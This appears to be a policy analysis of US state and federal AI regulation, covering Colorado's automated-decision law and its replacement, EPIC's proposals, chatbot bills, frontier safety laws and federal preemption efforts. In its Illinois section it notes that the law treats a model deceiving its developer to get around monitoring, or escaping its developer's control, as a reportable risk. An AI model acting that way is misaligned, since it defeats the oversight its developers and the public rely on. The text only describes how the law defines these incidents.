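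The act never took effect. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the act would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, arguing that the act "compels discrimination" and so violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. If courts accept that argument, EPIC's outright ban on discriminatory effects would be at least as vulnerable as the act.

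Colorado's attorney general joined xAI in asking for the pause, as Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* explains. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted their joint motion in its *Minute Order* (2026), dated April 27. The order barred the attorney general from enforcing the act but didn't decide whether any part of it was unconstitutional. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, wrote that the court "fully blocked enforcement," which suggests a defeat for Colorado even though its attorney general had requested the pause too.

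The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session. It protects companies from enforcement over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI can make that request up to 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so unless the court changes the order, companies could break the new law for weeks or months without risking a penalty from the state.

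Polis signed the replacement on May 14, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps some rights for individuals but drops most of the duties to prevent harm.

| | EPIC's scorecard | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Outright ban | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
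| Testing | Tests before use, then yearly independent audits | Risk management programs and impact assessments | None |
| Notice before the decision | Yes, with a right to opt out | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Human review after a rejection | On request | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Private right of action | Yes | None | None |

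In Colorado, the applicant would find a notice about the software on the employer's website. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer would have to describe the software's role in the decision. She could correct wrong data about herself but not the resulting score. Only the attorney general could enforce these rights, and the employer would usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. She could still sue under the state's discrimination law.

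EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement law removes the duty of care, the risk programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It also criticized the lack of private lawsuits and the exemptions, including those for many insurers and health care organizations, which don't apply when they hire people.

The loss of testing is the most serious of these. To win a discrimination case, the applicant would probably need to show how the software treated other people like her, and the new law doesn't make the employer gather that evidence. The loss of the duty of care matters less, because discrimination remains illegal and EPIC never considered the duty sufficient. Enforcement also looks limited. For the law's first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need less than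 half of one additional employee.

Colorado's replacement law covers a wide range of systems. A system that ranks job applicants is covered if its ranking is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even when a recruiter makes the final decision. California's rules, which take effect the same day, cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. If a recruiter properly reviewed the application, the employer would fall outside California's rules but still be subject to Colorado's.

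### Chatbots

Chatbots mostly talk to people rather than make decisions about them, so EPIC wrote a separate model bill with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) applies much of EPIC's thinking on privacy to conversations with chatbots. Companies could not sell chat logs or, in most cases, keep them for more than five years. They would need an adult's consent to train a model on what that person typed, and could not train on what minors typed.

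The bill also bans using chat logs to choose ads. This is stricter than the Vermont privacy bill Fitzgerald defended in 2025, which would have let companies match ads to the page a person was reading. Under the chatbot bill, if someone had just asked about trails, a company could not use that question to show them an ad for hiking boots.

Chatbot companies would have to tell users they are talking to a machine at the start of a conversation, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks. They would also have to assess their chatbots for risks such as suicide attempts, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and publish information about the results every quarter. For users they know or should know are under 18, they would have to turn off features that create an unreasonable risk of these harms. Users could sue for at least $5,000 for each violation of the privacy rules.

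The liability clause goes furthest. It would make a company liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a summary of the proposal, compares this to holding a company responsible for a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. But someone injured by a charger normally has to show that it was defective. The clause doesn't mention defects, so a chatbot company might have to pay for an injury that no better design would have prevented.

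EPIC (2026) says Maryland's S.B. 827 follows the model bill. In her written testimony that March, Williams argued that the bill was on strong constitutional ground because it did not regulate "any content or expression" (EPIC, 2026). That claim is too sweeping, since the bill requires notices about what chatbots are and what advice they are qualified to give. The bill might still survive a challenge, because courts uphold many rules against misleading commercial claims. EPIC (2026) was more worried about a rival Maryland bill, H.B. 952, which it called ineffective and an invitation to lawsuits.

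S.B. 827 seems not to have become law. When Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July, EPIC (2026) celebrated the bill but named no state that had enacted the model. Colorado did pass a chatbot law that year, though it focuses more on minors than EPIC's model does. It requires companies to estimate users' ages and adopt procedures for conversations about suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. EPIC's model gives most of its protections to everyone, so they depend less on guessing who is a child.

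### Industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and the workplace software company Workday, accepts some of what EPIC wants. In April, its witness Meghan Pensyl told Illinois senators that companies should have to run risk management programs and conduct impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI (Pensyl 2026, *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*). Colorado repealed both requirements five weeks later.

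She opposed mandatory outside audits, saying that no professional body certifies AI auditors, the standards are unfinished, and auditors might need access to trade secrets or personal data. EPIC would require auditors to have qualifications suited to the industry they examine, but its scorecard doesn't specify who would set or check those qualifications. A legislature could reasonably start with internal assessments and add outside audits once such standards exist.

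Pensyl also wants each company to answer only for what it controls. One company may build a model, another may put it into hiring software, and a third may use that software to rank applicants. EPIC's scorecard also has different duties for developers and deployers, but it would let people sue both. That helps an applicant who can't tell whether the fault lies in the software or in how the employer used it. Colorado's replacement is a sensible compromise for discrimination cases. Under it, courts divide responsibility by fault, developers answer only for uses they intended or marketed, and neither side can usually use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

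She made a similar argument against product liability, under which a company can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. A developer can't control how every customer uses its system. This objection is weaker against EPIC's chatbot bill, because the company that builds a popular chatbot often runs it too.

Other trade groups want Colorado's law to cover fewer systems. CCIA (2026) argues that the law's threshold is much lower than California's and could disrupt routine business. EPIC worries more about companies deciding for themselves that a law doesn't apply to them. California guards against this by requiring a reviewer who understands the software's output, analyzes it and has the authority to change the decision. But a regulator would find it hard to tell from outside whether a recruiter had analyzed the output or just accepted the software's ranking. In October, EPIC and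 its partners told Colorado that its draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had not estimated what its rules would cost businesses. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. In its Maryland testimony, EPIC argued that private lawsuits would save the attorney general money, but it did not estimate what compliance would cost employers. EPIC's model privacy bill protects small businesses from private lawsuits, but its AI scorecard has no exception for them, so a small firm that bought ranking software would need the same yearly independent audit as a national chain.

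## Frontier AI safety laws and the fight over state authority

The software that ranked the job applicant might run on a large general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. California, New York and Illinois now regulate the companies that build the most powerful of these models. Their frontier AI laws address catastrophic risks, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, so none of the three would help the applicant. Attempts to override state AI laws have threatened both these laws and the ones EPIC wants.

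### Three state laws

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on December 19, after Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval conditional on an amendment. The two laws originally differed considerably, but the amendment, which Hochul signed in March 2026, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California," Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier*. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, while California has special protections for whistleblowers.

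Illinois came third when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and main safety duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

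Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the three laws' transparency rules "substantially identical," so the Illinois text is a fair guide to how all of them work. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

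The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

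A large developer has to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law.

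The main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones, general description of its practices. Fitzgerald's complaint about privacy laws based on disclosed purposes also applies here, because under both kinds of law the company largely writes the rule it has to follow.

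### How they differ from EPIC's scorecard

| | EPIC's scorecard | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Using a system to help make a consequential decision | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue |
| Harm | Discrimination and other harm to individuals | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Don't discriminate; test the system and stop using it if it is biased | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
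| Yearly independent audit | Of the system | Of the company's compliance |
| Enforcement | Government and private lawsuits | Attorney general; no private lawsuits |

These approaches barely overlap. EPIC's rules would cover a simple formula that ranks job applicants, but no frontier law would. A chatbot that helped someone make a nerve agent would fall under the frontier laws, though it would make no consequential decision about anyone. A state that wants to address both problems needs both kinds of law.

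Both approaches use audits. EPIC's auditor would check whether the ranking software works and whether it discriminates, while the Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed the act and its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by giving them the least trouble. That risk is real, and EPIC's scorecard, whose rule on auditors' qualifications is vague, doesn't remove it either.

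Incident reports and whistleblower protection could also help the job applicant, but not as Illinois has written them. An employer's software could reject thousands of disabled applicants without causing a critical safety incident. An engineer who reported this would probably have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

EPIC has raised concerns about AI safety as well as discrimination. In May 2025 it joined more than 140 organizations in a letter to Congress that mentioned the "unpredictable safety risks posed by this nascent industry" (EPIC, 2025). But the letter predates all three frontier laws and was about whether states could regulate AI at all, so it isn't evidence that EPIC or Fitzgerald supports or opposes any of them.

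### The 2025 moratorium

The letter opposed a provision in House Republicans' budget bill that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas championed a version that tied the ban to federal funding. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that the ban would override her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from AI imitation.

On June 30, Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise. The ban would last five years and spare some laws if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC objected that a law against AI-driven harm usually has to burden AI more than other technology, so the exception might not protect even the ELVIS Act. Fitzgerald said the repeated rewrites showed that members of Congress knew "a sweeping ban on state-level AI regulation simply does not work" (EPIC, 2025). She urged the Senate to remove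 the provision.

Rewrites are a normal part of bargaining, so they were weak evidence for her claim. Much stronger evidence came the next day, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, on an amendment from Blackburn herself.

The idea returned in November, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and President Trump endorsed putting a moratorium in the annual defense bill. Butler (2025) wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the plan lacked support among the bill's negotiators and in the Senate, and that prominent Republican governors opposed it. The bill text released on December 7 did not include the moratorium.

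### Attempts without Congress

Four days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to look for ways to override state laws.

Butler argued that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. He also disputed the legal basis for the order's main parts, arguing that the communications commission has no authority over AI companies, that Congress had not allowed the administration to withhold the broadband money, and that the Justice Department could not sue states over these laws on its own. He predicted that the department would instead join cases companies had brought.

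xAI's case against Colorado showed that prediction was right. But Butler may have underestimated how much pressure this could create, because Colorado replaced its law before the court ruled on it. Leading Democrats there already had doubts about the law, so it is hard to measure how much the department affected the outcome.

In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." It would stop states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon," and from penalizing developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated sexual abuse material, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. EPIC called the framework "light on protection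 and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems," Broadband Breakfast reported.

In July, the FTC acted on the executive order by asking for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under it, federal law would override a law like Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had already replaced, where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law." EPIC has the stronger argument. Federal law does override state laws that conflict with it, but courts decide whether a conflict exists, and an agency's policy statement can't create one. A company could still cite the statement in court, and a cautious legislature might take it as a warning.

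### The Great American AI Act

Objections about legal authority are much weaker against Congress, which can override state law if it has the votes. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the SECURE Data Act, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put the country behind China, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

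Unlike the moratorium, the draft would in return have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, as the three states do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would have received $100 million a year, licensed independent auditors and written rules for them.

Bullock considers this the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far. He argues that Illinois can't run a complicated audit program for companies based in other states, while the federal government could at least learn to. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, so that a vague one would no longer be enough to comply. He admits that this depends on the Commerce Department, whose secretary has shown little interest in AI safety.

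He nevertheless concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too much. He worries most about it blocking laws that states have not passed yet. State legislatures have moved much faster than Congress, and as models become more dangerous, states may pass laws that looked politically impossible in 2026. The draft would have blocked many of those laws for three years, and Congress might not have improved its own law during that time.

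His argument is persuasive because he wants federal regulation and would give up state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports in exchange for federal rules on the same subjects. EPIC accepted a similar bargain on privacy when it supported ADPPA.

More than 100 organizations and individuals signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter urging Congress to reject the draft. EPIC is not among the listed signatories, but that doesn't mean it supported the draft.

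### Where does development end?

The draft's supporters said that states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The letter's signatories replied that the distinction between development and deployment "falls apart" in practice, because developers make a model safe mainly by training it. If a state bans chatbots from explaining how to build a biological weapon, a company may have to retrain its model to comply, and a court might then treat the ban as a regulation of AI development.

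They overstated this by calling training the only way to comply. A company can also filter a model's answers, restrict who uses it or keep it out of a particular market. But filters are often unreliable, and a court could well judge a law by its effect rather than its wording. Bullock cites a case in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. He expects courts to read the draft in the same way, although its phrase "specifically regulating" is narrower than the SECURE Data Act's "relates to."

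The line would be awkward to apply to the measures in EPIC's AI scorecard. A state could probably still require employers to tell applicants about software that ranks them and let them appeal to a person. A rule requiring developers to test the software for bias before selling it would be at greater risk, because the draft counted some safety evaluations before deployment as development. Even a ban on discriminatory results might be vulnerable if retraining the model were the only practical way to fix the bias. A general civil rights law would be safer, since the draft exempted "generally applicable" laws.

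Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's new law and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. Colorado's law is a doubtful example because much of it regulates how employers and other deployers treat people. Even so, a company could use the uncertainty to delay enforcement. The coalition warned that an attorney general with a small budget might drop a strong case rather than spend years arguing over the word "development."

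### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override before introducing the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors, and enforce general laws. This is close to the trade Bullock had asked for, and it would not affect most of what EPIC wants from an AI law.

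The word "new" in the clause could mean that existing state laws survive, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

The bill is stronger than those state laws. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could choose to help enforce it. The largest developers would have to undergo an audit of whether they had followed the rules and hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

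This last power addresses a problem that arose in June, when the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock called the government's response improvised and possibly unlawful. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

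Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the changes but said serious problems remained. The override would begin immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. The override also had no end date, whereas the draft had limited it to three years. Congress could solve the first problem simply by leaving the state laws in force until the federal audits begin.

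On November 19, Trahan proposed going further. In an updated summary, she called for "floor preemption," the approach Fitzgerald favors for privacy. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, she promised to release the full text later. Democrats will control the House from January, so her version may have a better chance there than the July version.

If the federal law is a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. The July bill's main duties applied only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Illinois law's threshold is based only on annual revenue. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would owe those duties in Illinois but not under the federal bill, while a startup that had spent $2 billion but earned little might owe them only under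 the federal bill. Neither law is more protective in every case, so the bill would need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual clauses.

### One national standard

Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued for national rules at a panel in Washington on December 1, which Butler also attended. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wants consistent rules that companies can follow in all 50 states. He said that states might define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. Small firms might respond by leaving some states.

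His argument is weakest for frontier laws. Small firms are exempt from most of the duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, says the three similar state laws already amount to a national standard in practice. Illinois lets a developer comply by following a federal law that is at least as strict, once the state has approved it for that purpose. The argument is stronger for automated decisions, where a small employer could face different definitions in Colorado and California.

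Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, proposed to the panel a different division of labor, in which Congress would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states would keep authority over subjects such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. His proposal in Utah doesn't fit neatly into that division, since it would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, much as the frontier laws do. He withdrew it earlier this year and plans to bring it back.

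Butler agreed that Congress should lead, and said it should match the strongest state protections in federal law. Courts would then apply ordinary conflict preemption, which overrides a state law only when it directly conflicts with a federal one. This is close to the standard Fitzgerald set for privacy in June, and it avoids the question of which law is more protective.

But it would not give Schruers what he wants. Two states can require different notices, deadlines and audit reports without either conflicting with federal law, and a company would still have to comply with both sets of requirements. Butler's answer to that burden, like Fitzgerald's answer on privacy, depends on states leaving a strong federal law alone. Passing such a law would require Congress to adopt nationwide protections that most state legislatures have not enacted.
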